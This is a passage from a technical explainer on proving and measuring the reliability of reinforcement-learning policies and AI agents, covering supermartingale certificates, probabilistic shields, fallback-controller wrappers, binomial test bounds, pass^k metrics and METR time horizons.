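This also gives a guarantee with a deadline. By Markov's inequality, at most 5% of runs last longer than 500 moves. Since the robot falls off in at most 13.2% of runs, it arrives within 500 moves with probability at least 81.8%.

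### Training a neural network as a certificate

It was easy to guess a certificate for the walkway. For a robot with continuous coordinates and a neural network as its policy, the engineer can train a second neural network to serve as $V$. Žikelić, Lechner, Henzinger and Chatterjee developed this approach and call the function a reach-avoid supermartingale. To prove a success probability of at least $p$, it has to meet four conditions:

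- $V$ is never negative.
- $V$ is at most 1 in every starting state.
- $V$ is at least $1/(1-p)$ in every unsafe state.
- Outside the target, wherever $V$ is below $1/(1-p)$, it falls by at least $\varepsilon$ on average with the next move.

For $p = 0.95$, $V$ must be at least 20 in every unsafe state. If each run stops when it reaches the target or when $V$ reaches 20, then every run eventually stops with probability 1, because $V$ keeps falling on average. By the maximal inequality, $V$ reaches 20 in at most one run in twenty. In all other runs, the robot reaches the target without entering an unsafe state. This guarantee applies to each starting state separately.

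Training can only test these conditions at a finite number of states, so a learner and a verifier take turns. The learner adjusts the network, and possibly the policy, until the conditions hold at a set of sample states. The verifier then checks whether the conditions hold everywhere. It returns any states where they might not hold, and the learner adds these to its samples and trains again.

One way to check infinitely many states is to divide the space into small cells and test the centre of each. The verifier also needs a limit on how quickly the tested quantities change, to set a margin that covers the rest of the cell. Suppose the average fall in $V$ changes by at most 10 per unit of distance, and the margin can be at most 0.01. Each cell can then extend at most 0.001 from its centre along each coordinate, so the verifier needs 500 cells per unit of length. A region one unit wide has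 250,000 cells in two dimensions, 125 million in three and 62.5 billion in four.

Other verifiers calculate guaranteed bounds on a network's output over a whole region at once. Malaniya and colleagues point to α,β-CROWN, an open-source example that can use larger regions where the bounds are tight and split regions where they are loose.

A policy may be reliable even if the learner and verifier fail to find a certificate for it. The network may be too small to represent a valid certificate, or the margins may be too large. The engineer can try a lower $p$, which makes the third condition easier to meet.

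### A certificate for the wrong model

The proof assumes that the model's transition probabilities are correct. Suppose the robot on the walkway actually moves forward with probability 0.55 instead of 0.6. The function $(2/3)^x$ then rises by about 4% per move on average, so it is no longer a supermartingale. The robot falls off in 26.8% of runs, twice the certificate's bound.

If the engineer knows only that the probability is at least 0.55, the function $(9/11)^x$ is a valid certificate for every such model. But it only proves that the robot falls off in at most 36.7% of runs, which is more than three times the actual failure rate if the true probability is 0.6. Allowing for model errors loosens the bound, so a reliable policy may not be certified for a requirement it meets.

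### Shielding an agent while it learns

A certificate does not cover accidents during training. A shield restricts the agent's actions from the start of training. Earlier shields mostly blocked any action that could violate a safety rule. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) describes a shield that allows some risk but limits the probability of ever entering an unsafe state to a chosen number $p$.

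Their method adds a number $q$ to the state. This safety level is the highest probability of failure that the agent may still incur from that point on, and it starts at $p$. When the agent chooses an action, it also chooses a new safety level $q(s')$ for every state $s'$ that might come next. The shield imposes two conditions:

$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,q(s')\le q,\qquad q(s')\ge\beta(s').$$

Here $\beta(s')$ is the lowest probability of failure that any policy can achieve from $s'$, or a slightly higher estimate of it. $\beta$ is 1 in an unsafe state. The agent may also choose between actions at random, and the sum then averages over them.

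In the delivery robot's depot, the ditch is the only unsafe state, and $p = 0.05$. The ramp leads to the ditch with probability 0.1, so always taking the ramp requires a safety level of at least 0.1. The shield therefore forbids always taking the ramp, but it permits tossing a fair coin between the ramp and the tunnel, because half of 0.1 is 0.05.

The agent can also take more risk where it is most useful and less elsewhere. Suppose a move leads to one of two corridors with equal probability, and only the left one has a risky shortcut worth taking. An agent with a safety level of 0.05 can choose a level of 0.1 for the left corridor and 0 for the right, since these average 0.05. A fixed limit on the risk of each action would rule out this choice. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if $\beta$ is exact, the best policy under the shield is also the best of all policies that meet the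 original limit. If $\beta$ is only approximate, the return approaches the best possible as the estimate improves, as long as some policy stays strictly below the limit.

### Why the limit holds during training

The safety level is a supermartingale because, by the first condition, it never rises on average. It starts at $p$ and equals 1 in every unsafe state, so by the maximal inequality, the agent enters an unsafe state with probability at most $p$.

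This argument doesn't depend on how the agent chooses among the permitted actions. It applies to an untrained network that acts almost at random and to the final policy, so the limit holds in every episode of training.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues describe this as learning without constraint violations. Accidents can still happen, because the constraint only limits their probability. With $p = 0.01$, a thousand training episodes may include about ten accidents on average without violating the constraint.

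If the values of $\beta$ are too low, the agent could choose a safety level that no policy can maintain, so the researchers use the upper bound from interval iteration. They also require every state to have an action that keeps the average of $\beta$ over the next states at or below its value in the current state, so the agent always has a permitted action.

### What the shield needs to know

The shield requires only the transition probabilities that affect whether the agent ends up in an unsafe state, so it doesn't need the rewards. In one experiment, an agent in a version of Pac-Man collected coins while avoiding a ghost. The positions of the remaining coins don't affect the danger, so the researchers left them out when they calculated $\beta$. The simplified model still had more than 100,000 states.

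In another experiment, an agent had to cross a 20×20 grid with lava in the middle, and each move had a 4% chance of going in a random other direction. The agent earned 1 for reaching the far side, and its probability of falling into the lava could be at most 0.01. Without a shield, the standard PPO algorithm quickly learned to go straight ahead, which is the best route if safety doesn't matter. With the shield, PPO took much longer to learn, but its return came close to 1. It learned to use a bridge in one version of the grid and a path around the lava in the other.

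The shielded agent stayed within its safety limit throughout training in every experiment. Two established methods for constrained training, CPO and PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, also seemed to learn the constraint, but neither achieved a good return in every environment.

A shield can also guarantee a success rate if the engineer adds the number of remaining moves to the state and labels a missed deadline as unsafe. The agent then has to reach its target on time to avoid the unsafe states. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues only consider avoiding unsafe states, and without the deadline, an agent that never moves may be safe but never reach its target.

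For example, the delivery robot might have to reach the office within five moves with probability at least 0.95, so $p$ is 0.05. If it takes the hallway, it misses this deadline with probability 0.026, so the shield permits the hallway. If the robot waits for two moves first, that probability rises to 0.16. The shield then allows the hallway or the ramp only as part of a random choice that includes the tunnel.

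If the model is wrong, the shield goes wrong in the same way as a certificate. If the ramp is more slippery than in the model, the shield still permits the coin toss, because it calculates safety levels from the model and doesn't compare them with how often the robot actually fails. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the safety-relevant probabilities is a strong assumption, and suggest that future methods could learn cautious estimates of them along the way.

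No shield exists if even the safest policy fails with probability above $p$. If the estimate of $\beta$ is too high, the engineer may wrongly conclude that the requirement is impossible to meet.

### Using a controller that already works

Many engineers already have a controller that reaches the target, but slowly or inefficiently. Malaniya and colleagues call this controller the fallback policy. Their method, CALF-Wrapper, combines it with a learned policy that has a higher return but no guarantee of reaching the target. The method needs no model of the environment.

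CALF-Wrapper builds on an earlier algorithm, CALF ("Critic as a Lyapunov Function"). The critic is a network, trained alongside the policy, that estimates the expected return from each state. A Lyapunov function is a quantity that keeps falling as a system approaches its goal, and a supermartingale certificate is its counterpart for random systems. CALF treats the negative of the critic's estimate as a Lyapunov function and solves an optimization problem at every step to make it fall. CALF-Wrapper leaves the trained networks unchanged and only decides which policy acts.

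It stores a reference value, which starts as the critic's estimate for the first state. At each step it then applies the following rule:

1. In the target set, use the fallback policy.
2. If the critic's estimate is above the reference value by at least a threshold $\nu$, use the learned policy and make this estimate the new reference value.
3. Otherwise, use the learned policy anyway with probability $p_{\text{relax}}\lambda^t$, where $t$ is the number of steps so far and $\lambda$ is below 1.
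4. In all other cases, use the fallback policy.

Suppose the reference value is −100 and $\nu$ is 1. If the estimates at the next three states are −99.5, −98 and −97.5, only the second is high enough, and the reference value rises to −98. The fallback policy acts at the other two steps, unless the random exception applies.

### Why the guarantee carries over

The proof shows that the learned policy acts only a finite number of times. Each time it acts because of the critic, the reference value rises by at least $\nu$. The critic's estimate has an upper limit, which the engineer can enforce by capping it. If the limit is 0 and the reference value starts at −100, $\nu = 1$ allows at most 100 such steps. The expected number of random exceptions is at most $p_{\text{relax}}/(1-\lambda)$, so their number is also finite with probability 1. For example, this bound is 100 if $p_{\text{relax}} = 1$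 and $\lambda = 0.99$.

After the learned policy takes its last action, the fallback policy acts alone. If the fallback policy reaches the target from every state with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, the combined policy does too.

Nobody can tell at the time whether an action is the learned policy's last, so Malaniya and colleagues start the proof from a fixed step $k$. The probability that the fallback acts alone from step $k$ onwards and still fails is at most $\varepsilon$. As $k$ grows, the runs in which the fallback has taken over by step $k$ come to include almost all runs, so the total failure probability is also at most $\varepsilon$.

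This argument does not depend on the quality of the learned policy or the critic. In one test, the researchers added random noise to the critic's estimates, with a standard deviation of up to 200 times the threshold. The system still reached the target in all 100 trials on each task. With the strongest noise, its return on two of the four tasks fell close to that of the fallback policy alone. This is probably because one large overestimate raises the reference value so far that later estimates rarely exceed it.

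But the fallback policy has to work from every state the learned policy might reach, so the theorem doesn't apply to the delivery robot's building, which has a ditch. The rule also doesn't prevent collisions or other unsafe events on the way to the target.

If a model is available, a shield can solve the ditch problem. The shield's safety proof works with any upper bound on the unavoidable risk that passes the one-step check, and the fallback policy's failure probability is such a bound. The shield then lets the learned policy enter only states from which the fallback can still keep the total risk below the limit.

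### How long arrival may take

The theorem includes no deadline, and the number of learned actions, though finite, can be very large. On the pendulum task in the experiments, the threshold was about 0.0155 and the critic's upper limit was 0. If the reference value started at −300, the critic could select the learned policy more than 19,000 times, but an episode had only 200 steps.

Malaniya and colleagues also prove a bound with a deadline, under stronger assumptions. The engineer must know an upper limit on the expected distance from the target after any number of fallback steps. Suppose the critic can select the learned policy at most $\tau$ times and there are no random exceptions from step $t$ onwards. Then at most $\tau + t$ learned actions interrupt the fallback policy, so one of the first $(\tau+t+1)\,\ell$ steps must begin an uninterrupted stretch of $\ell$ fallback steps.

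If $\tau = 50$, $\ell = 100$, $p_{\text{relax}} = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, then with probability 0.99 there are no exceptions from step 149 onwards, which gives a deadline of 20,000 steps. To prove a 95% chance of coming close to the target by then, the engineer must also show that 100 fallback steps bring the expected distance below about 1/1,800 of the distance that counts as close. The fallback policy might need only 100 steps on its own. The researchers didn't calculate this bound for their experiments.

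### Results on four simulated tasks

The researchers tested CALF-Wrapper on four tasks: balancing a pendulum, swinging up a pole on a cart, steering an underwater vehicle around a contaminated zone, and guiding a robot that could collect a treasure before reaching its goal. They compared it with the fallback policy, the learned policy alone, and a policy trained with a Lagrange multiplier to limit the probability of missing the goal.

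They also tried six settings for the random exceptions and recommend one called Guarded, which sets $\lambda$ so that the learned policy would act in about 10% of the steps in an episode through exceptions alone. The table shows mean returns on three tasks with well-trained policies. The figures in brackets are the share of 100 trials that ended in the target set.

| Task | Fallback | Learned policy alone | Lagrangian | CALF-Wrapper, Guarded |
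|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −373 (100%) | −341 (77%) | −274 (100%) | −203 (100%) |
| Pole on a cart | −763 (100%) | −625 (92%) | −557 (100%) | −481 (100%) |
| Underwater vehicle | −660 (100%) | −539 (100%) | −577 (100%) | −498 (100%) |

On the treasure task, Guarded always reached the goal and had an average return of 33, compared with −30 for the fallback policy. The Lagrangian policy reached the goal in 99% of trials and had a lower return than Guarded.

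Guarded's advantage over the fallback policy was statistically significant on all four tasks, but its advantage over the learned policy was significant only for the pendulum and the underwater vehicle. The fallback policy supplied about 56% of the actions on the treasure task and about 84% on the others, so even a small share of learned actions raised the return considerably.

With poorly trained policies, Guarded reached the goal in every trial, while the learned policy alone never reached it on the pendulum and reached it in only 5% of trials with the underwater vehicle. But a poor learned policy can lower the return. The underwater vehicle's return averaged −1,889 with Guarded, compared with −660 with the fallback policy alone. An engineer who doesn't know whether the learned policy is good may therefore get a higher return by using only the fallback policy.

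About halfway through training, as measured by return, the Lagrangian policy had the higher return on two of the four tasks. It also runs without a fallback policy once trained.

The theorem's guarantee of eventually reaching the target is little help in predicting success within a finite episode. The same guarantee applies to all of these settings, yet with the poorly trained underwater vehicle, the success rate fell from 100% with Guarded to 45% when exceptions alone made up about half of the steps, and to 10% when they made up about 95%. For a particular episode length, the evidence is the 100 trials, and 100 successes in 100 trials are still consistent with a small failure rate.

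All of these tests were simulations. Malaniya and colleagues name tests on physical systems as the next step.

### Phasing the fallback out

An engineer may want a policy that works without the old controller, perhaps because the controller relies on sensors the final product won't have. In *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique*, Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same selection rule during training but gradually hand control to the learned policy.

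At first, about 20% of the steps in an episode are exceptions, and the fallback policy chooses the action in most of the others. Between episodes, the method raises both $p_{\text{relax}}$ and $\lambda$ until they reach 1. From then on, every step is an exception, so the learned policy chooses every action. In the experiments, this happened after 2.7 million of the 3 million training steps.

The earlier proof no longer applies at that point, because it relied on the fallback policy taking over in the end. Bolychev and colleagues prove a weaker bound by comparing the learned policy on its own with the version that still has the fallback. Let $\Delta$ be the expected value of the largest distance between the two trajectories during an episode. Suppose the version with the fallback comes within a distance $d$ of the target and stays there until the end of the episode with probability at least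 $1-\varepsilon$. Then for any extra distance $\delta$,

$$P(\text{the learned policy settles within } d+\delta)\;\ge\;1-\varepsilon-\frac{\Delta}{\delta}.$$

The last term comes from Markov's inequality, which bounds the probability that the trajectories are more than $\delta$ apart. If they stay within $\delta$ of each other and one settles within $d$ of the target, the other must settle within $d+\delta$ of the target.

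With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, $\Delta = 1$ cm and $\delta = 20$ cm, the learned policy succeeds with probability at least 0.93, although success now means reaching a wider region. If $\Delta$ is 10 cm, the bound drops to 0.48, and at 20 cm the bound gives no guarantee.

The bound can be loose even if removing the fallback makes no difference. Bolychev and colleagues define $\Delta$ using two independent runs from the same starting state. In a random environment, two runs of the same policy can end up far apart, for example because they pass an obstacle on different sides. $\Delta$ can therefore be large even if both runs reach the target every time. The theorem also holds if both simulated runs use the same random disturbances, which can make $\Delta$ smaller.

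The experiments with the underwater vehicle and the treasure-collecting robot compared the method with standard training and with residual reinforcement learning, which adds a learned correction to the old controller's action. The method had the highest success rates both during training and after the fallback was gone. Its rate fell slightly near the end of training, when the fallback policy could no longer correct mistakes in time. The paper presents its theorem about the training phase as an explanation of the high success rates, not a guarantee, because the theorem assumes episodes of unlimited length.

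Both methods require a simple controller, and the researchers chose tasks for which one was easy to write. They note that such a controller is hard to build for complex walking tasks, such as controlling a humanoid robot.

The engineer also has to estimate two quantities in the bound for the learned policy, $\Delta$ and the value of $\varepsilon$ for the chosen episode length. Bolychev and colleagues estimate $\Delta$ by simulating many pairs of runs, one with the fallback and one without. An engineer who does this could also simply count how many of the runs without the fallback reach the target.

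## How many test runs it takes to show that a policy is reliable

Counting successes needs no model of the environment and no proof about the policy, unlike a certificate. The engineer runs the finished policy many times and calculates how high its failure rate could be, given the number of failures. The procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze the policy. Further training produces a different policy, and the earlier runs don't apply to it.
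2. Fix the definition of success, including any deadline.
3. Decide how many runs to make and how many failures to accept.
4. Draw the starting state and every disturbance at random for each run, in the proportions expected in use.
5. Count the failures and calculate an upper bound on the failure rate.

### Why the mean return is a poor test

Policy B returns 1,000 in 2% of runs and 0 in the rest, so its return has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 140. The average over 100 runs therefore has a standard error of 14, which is large compared with the mean of 20. In the 13% of such tests that contain no success, the engineer sees an average of 0 and an estimated standard error of 0, which wrongly suggests that the measurement is perfectly precise.

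In almost all of the other 87%, B has a higher mean than policy A, which succeeds in 95% of runs. Reducing the standard error to 1 would take 19,600 runs and would only make the engineer more certain that B has the higher mean.

The number of successes is much more informative. If B succeeds in 2 of 100 runs, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that its success probability is below 6.2%.

### The exact binomial bound

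Suppose a policy fails with probability $q$ in each run, independently of the other runs. The probability of no failures in $N$ runs is $(1-q)^N$. For $q = 0.01$ and $N = 299$, this is just under 5%, and it is lower for larger $q$. So if an engineer requires 299 runs without failure before claiming a failure rate below 1%, a policy with a failure rate of 1% or more has at most a 5% chance of passing.

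The number of failure-free runs needed for 95% confidence is

$$N\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)},$$

or roughly $3/q$. Showing a failure rate below 5% takes 59 runs, and showing one below 0.1% takes 2,995.

If the policy fails $k$ times, the upper bound is the value of $q$ at which $k$ or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly 5%:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}q^i(1-q)^{N-i}=0.05.$$

The Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the failure rate is about 7.6% after three failures in 100 runs and 10.2% after five. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses this bound to certify policies whose inner workings are unknown, because the bound's confidence level holds for any number of runs and any true failure rate.

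A test that allows no failures needs the fewest runs, but it often rejects good policies. A policy that succeeds in 99% of runs has only a 55% chance of completing 59 runs without a failure. The table shows how many runs a test needs if it allows some failures.

| Failures allowed | Runs to show a failure rate below 5% | Runs to show a failure rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
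| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 |

With 153 runs and up to three failures, the same policy passes 93% of the time.

The engineer has to pick a row before the test. Suppose they plan 59 runs, extend the test to 93 if there is a failure, and extend it again to 124 if there are still too many failures. A policy with a failure rate of exactly 5% then passes about 9% of the time instead of 5%.

*How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024), a paper on testing robots, notes that the Clopper–Pearson bound can require more runs than necessary and recommends tighter, less common bounds. It also bounds the whole distribution of a performance score. The usual tool for that, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, gives the same margin at every threshold. With 100 runs and 95% confidence, the margin is about 12 percentage points. If 3 of the 100 runs returned less than 10, up to about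 15% of future runs might do so. This bound is looser than the Clopper–Pearson bound of 7.6%, but it remains valid if the engineer chooses the threshold after looking at the results.

### Errors that void the bound

Training usually produces many saved versions of a policy, called checkpoints. Suppose an engineer tests 20 checkpoints in 59 runs each, and every checkpoint has a true failure rate of 5%. The chance that at least one checkpoint completes its runs without a failure is 63%. If the engineer picks that checkpoint and reports the bound from the same runs, the 95% confidence level is wrong.

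The simplest correction is to test the chosen checkpoint in 59 fresh runs. The other is to divide the permitted 5% chance of error among the 20 checkpoints, which leaves 0.25% for each. Each checkpoint then needs 117 runs without failure, or 2,340 runs in total, but the engineer can choose any checkpoint that passes.

Pooling easy and hard starting states causes a different error. Suppose a robot never fails from its depot but fails in 10% of runs from a loading dock. If half of the test runs start at each place, the pooled failure rate is 5%. But if 90% of real deliveries start at the dock and the rest start at the depot, the robot will fail in 9% of all deliveries.

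Even when the test runs include each kind of start in the right proportion, the pooled failure rate can be low although the robot always fails from one place. An engineer who needs a guarantee for each kind of start therefore has to test each one separately. With five kinds, 90 runs from each without a failure (450 in total) show with 99% confidence for each kind that its failure rate is below 5%, and with at least 95% confidence that all five rates are.

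The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. To ensure this, *CORE-RL* draws a new starting state for each run and draws all the noise separately. Independence is harder to ensure on a physical robot. Suppose an engineer makes 300 runs over ten days, and whether the robot fails depends only on the day's weather. The test then contains ten independent observations rather than 300. If all ten days go well, the share of bad days could still be as high as 26%. Counting days instead of runs, the engineer would need 59 days, all good, to show that fewer than 5% are bad.

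More runs don't help if conditions in use differ from those in the test. Suppose a test without ice shows a failure rate below 1%, but 4% of real deliveries take place on ice. The robot might fail on all of those, so the bound for real use is 0.96 × 1% + 4%, or about 5%. The engineer can lower this bound only by testing on ice or by keeping the robot indoors when it's icy.

### Small samples in robotics

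Physical trials are slow, and researchers often report only ten or twenty. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which uses language models to set up training tasks for robots, ran ten trials for each method and task and published the 95% confidence interval for every possible number of successes. Using Wilson intervals, a common approximation, nine successes in ten are consistent with a success rate from 60% to 98%, and ten in ten with a rate of at least 72%. Each trial included generating and training a new policy, so the intervals describe how often the method works, not how often one finished policy succeeds.

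*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) recommends a statistical analysis alongside the raw success rate and, as an example, compares two robot policies on a pancake task. One succeeded in 15 of 18 trials (83%) and the other in 11 of 17 (65%). A Bayesian analysis, which starts with every success rate between 0 and 1 equally likely and then updates on the trials, gives an 11% probability that the policy with the lower score is actually better.

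Smaller differences take far more runs to detect. An engineer needs about 430 runs of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 90% and 95% at the usual 5% significance level.

Comparing training algorithms adds another source of randomness, because the same algorithm can produce a good policy in one training run and a bad one in the next. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2021 study of Atari game benchmarks, in which Agarwal and colleagues found that when researchers compare average scores from five training runs per game, a change that makes no real difference looks like an improvement more than half the time.

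Agarwal and colleagues propose the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best quarter and the worst quarter of the runs and averages the rest. It is less sensitive to one lucky run than the ordinary mean, but it can hide unreliable training, because an algorithm that fails completely in 5 of 20 training runs can get the same score as one that never fails.

### The breakfast robot

Flageat, Lim and Cully (2024), in *Beyond Expected Return*, study how much the return of a single trained policy varies between runs. They imagine a robot that cooks the best breakfast ever made on 85% of mornings and burns the eggs on the rest, about once a week. A second robot cooks a slightly worse breakfast every day. Both have the same expected return, but most users would probably prefer the second.

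They call the ability to obtain similar returns from run to run reproducibility, and they measure it mainly by the median absolute deviation (MAD). This is the median distance between a run's return and the median return, so a lower value means a more reproducible policy. An alternative is the interquartile range, the distance between the 25% and 75% quantiles. To rank policies, they subtract a multiple of the spread $\sigma$ from the average return $P$:

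$$\text{LCB}=P-\alpha\,\sigma.$$

The user sets $\alpha$ according to how much consistency matters. LCB stands for "lower confidence bound", but the formula has no confidence level and doesn't bound the failure rate.

Flageat and colleagues chose the MAD because outliers hardly affect it. This is a serious weakness for measuring reliability, since rare failures are outliers. Suppose every good breakfast is worth 100 and burnt eggs are worth 0. If a robot rarely burns the eggs, nearly all mornings score exactly 100, so the median is 100 and both the MAD and the interquartile range are 0. Neither measure distinguishes this robot from one that never burns the eggs.

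The same happens with policies A, B and C. All three have a MAD of 0, so the LCB equals the expected return and B ranks first for every $\alpha$. The standard deviation, also tried in an appendix, works better here. With $\alpha = 1$, the scores are 7.3 for A, 6.0 for C and −120 for B.

The researchers trained two simulated walking robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, with four algorithms. SAC and TD3 learn by estimating the value of individual actions. Evolution strategies (ES) make random changes to the policy's parameters and move towards those with a higher return over the whole run. R-ES is a version of ES that also rewards a low standard deviation. The researchers trained with each algorithm ten times, ran every final policy 256 times, and repeated this with several kinds of noise. The table shows their results with noise in the robots' actions.

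| Robot | Measure | ES | R-ES | SAC | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Average return | 4,349 | 4,790 | 6,752 | 5,003 |
| Ant | MAD | 0.87 | 0.55 | 119 | 108 |
| HalfCheetah | Average return | 2,213 | 2,819 | 4,701 | 3,462 |
| HalfCheetah | MAD | 182 | 134 | 210 | 139 |

On Ant, SAC had the highest average return but a spread about 200 times that of R-ES, so R-ES overtakes SAC in the LCB ranking once $\alpha$ exceeds about 17. When only the starting position varied, SAC's MAD was 1.7 on a return of about 7,300, and R-ES ranks first only if $\alpha$ exceeds roughly 1,300. Few users would give up 2,000 points of return to remove a variation of less than 2.

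Flageat and colleagues conclude that ES policies are consistently more reproducible, but their results for HalfCheetah are mixed. With noise in the policy's parameters, for example, SAC had a lower MAD (126) than ES (200). The results also don't show how often either robot fell over, so they can't establish a success probability.

### Language-model agents that succeed sometimes

A language-model agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a code editor or a company database. Researchers usually test an agent on a set of tasks and report pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt. Like a success rate averaged over starting states, a pass@1 of 50% could mean that the agent always solves half of the tasks and never the other half, or that it solves every task half the time.

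Repeating each task shows how consistently an agent succeeds. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) defines pass^k as the probability that all $k$ independent attempts at a task succeed. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, this is $p^k$. An agent with a 95% success rate per attempt has a $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, chance of succeeding ten times in a row. To raise that chance to 95%, it needs a success rate of about 99.5% per attempt.

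For a collection of tasks, researchers have to calculate pass^k for each task and then average. *WRIT* (2026) does so with the formula

$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i\in Q}\binom{c_i}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k},$$

where $Q$ is the set of tasks and $c_i$ is the number of successes in $n$ attempts at task $i$. The fraction is the share of all groups of $k$ attempts that contain only successes. With six successes in eight attempts and $k = 2$, it is 15/28, or 0.54.

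Raising the overall average success rate to the power $k$ can give a badly wrong estimate of pass^k, the chance that all $k$ attempts at a task succeed. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested agents on 507 business tasks with 20 attempts at each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a pass@1 of 58.31%. If every task had that success rate, its pass^20 would be about 0.002%, but the reported value is 46.89%. Astra must therefore succeed almost always on some tasks and rarely on others. It ranked fifth by pass@1 and second by pass^20.

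By contrast, pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Kimi-K3 had the highest pass@20 on the same tasks, 93.89%, but its pass^20 was only 17.60%, so it can solve nearly all of the tasks but only a small fraction of them dependably. Coding agents in *SWE Atlas* (2026) showed a similar gap with just three attempts, with pass@3 scores two to three times their pass^3 scores.

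*Bank-World* (2026) reports results from eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks. In one setting, a Gemini model passed 19 tasks at least once but none all eight times, while a Claude Opus model passed 17 at least once and six all eight times. The Gemini model therefore ranks higher by pass@8 (76% against 68%), but the Opus model ranks higher by pass^8 (24% against 0%).

The binomial bound applies to each task separately. Eight successes in eight attempts show, with 95% confidence, only that the success probability on that task is above 69%. Twenty successes in twenty attempts raise the bound to 86%. *Bank-World* notes that pass^k predicts future attempts only if the attempts are independent and the agent's configuration stays the same. A company that updates the agent's model has to repeat the test.

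Attempts at one task also provide little information about other tasks, so 20 attempts at each of 507 tasks are not 10,140 independent runs. *One Success Isn't Reliability* accounts for this when computing confidence intervals for pass@1 by resampling whole tasks, each with all 20 of its results.

### Why rewarding the best of k attempts is different

pass@k is a reasonable goal if someone can recognize the successful attempt and the failed ones do no harm. A programmer with a good set of automatic tests can generate ten programs and keep one that passes. A delivery robot can't discard nine lost parcels.

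Training can also use the best of $k$ attempts as its reward, which gives little incentive for reliability. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, and the reward is 1 when any of $k = 10$ attempts succeeds, the expected reward is $1-(1-p)^{10}$. Raising $p$ from 0.02 to 0.10 increases it from 0.18 to 0.65. Raising $p$ from 0.50 to 0.95 increases it by less than 0.001, although the probability that all ten attempts succeed rises from 0.001 to 0.60.

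If the reward is the highest return among the ten attempts, policy B looks even better, with an expected reward of about 183 compared with 10 for policy A.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) describes a more useful role for pass@k. If pass@k is much higher than pass@1, the agent can already find solutions but doesn't find them consistently, which is a reason to train it to find them more often. The reward should then be the success of a single attempt. The paper adds that pass@k doesn't predict or limit how well the agent will do after training.

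### Task lengths at 50% and 80% success

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures them by the length of the software tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on each task and records how often a model succeeds. As Witkin explains in *Against the METR graph*, it then fits a logistic curve of success against task length. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and its 80% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 80%.

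The two can differ greatly for the same model. On METR's original set of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. The curve has the form

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h_{50})^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the task length, $h_{50}$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ is about 0.8 for GPT-5. If the curve also held at higher success rates, GPT-5 would reach 95% only on tasks of up to about four minutes.

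That extrapolation is doubtful. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A small improvement can therefore greatly lengthen a time horizon in this range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

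METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026 and found a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Its 80% horizon was about 4 hours, according to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This figure is third-hand and presumably refers to 50% success.

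*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR had little evidence of where the model starts to fail, since it solved some of the hardest tasks. The estimate also depends on the set of tasks. When METR (2026) switched to a new set, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

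The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The estimated doubling time changed less, by under 10% in every variation of the analysis.

Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate doesn't address reliability at all, and that there are no data for 95% or 99%. The 80% horizon only partly addresses this objection, because its success rate is an average over different tasks of similar length. A model may always solve four out of every five tasks and never solve the fifth.

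Agents are also used in conditions that differ from the tests. Witkin notes that METR's original tasks all had automatic scoring, involved no other agents and rarely punished mistakes. Naam compares METR's horizons with data on AI agents doing research inside two companies. He finds that the agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, the latter adjusted upwards to allow for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Part of the gap with METR's results may come from who was timed, because an expert in the field can finish a task much faster than the generally skilled programmers METR uses for comparison.

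OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The success rate also varied by kind of work, with rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users.
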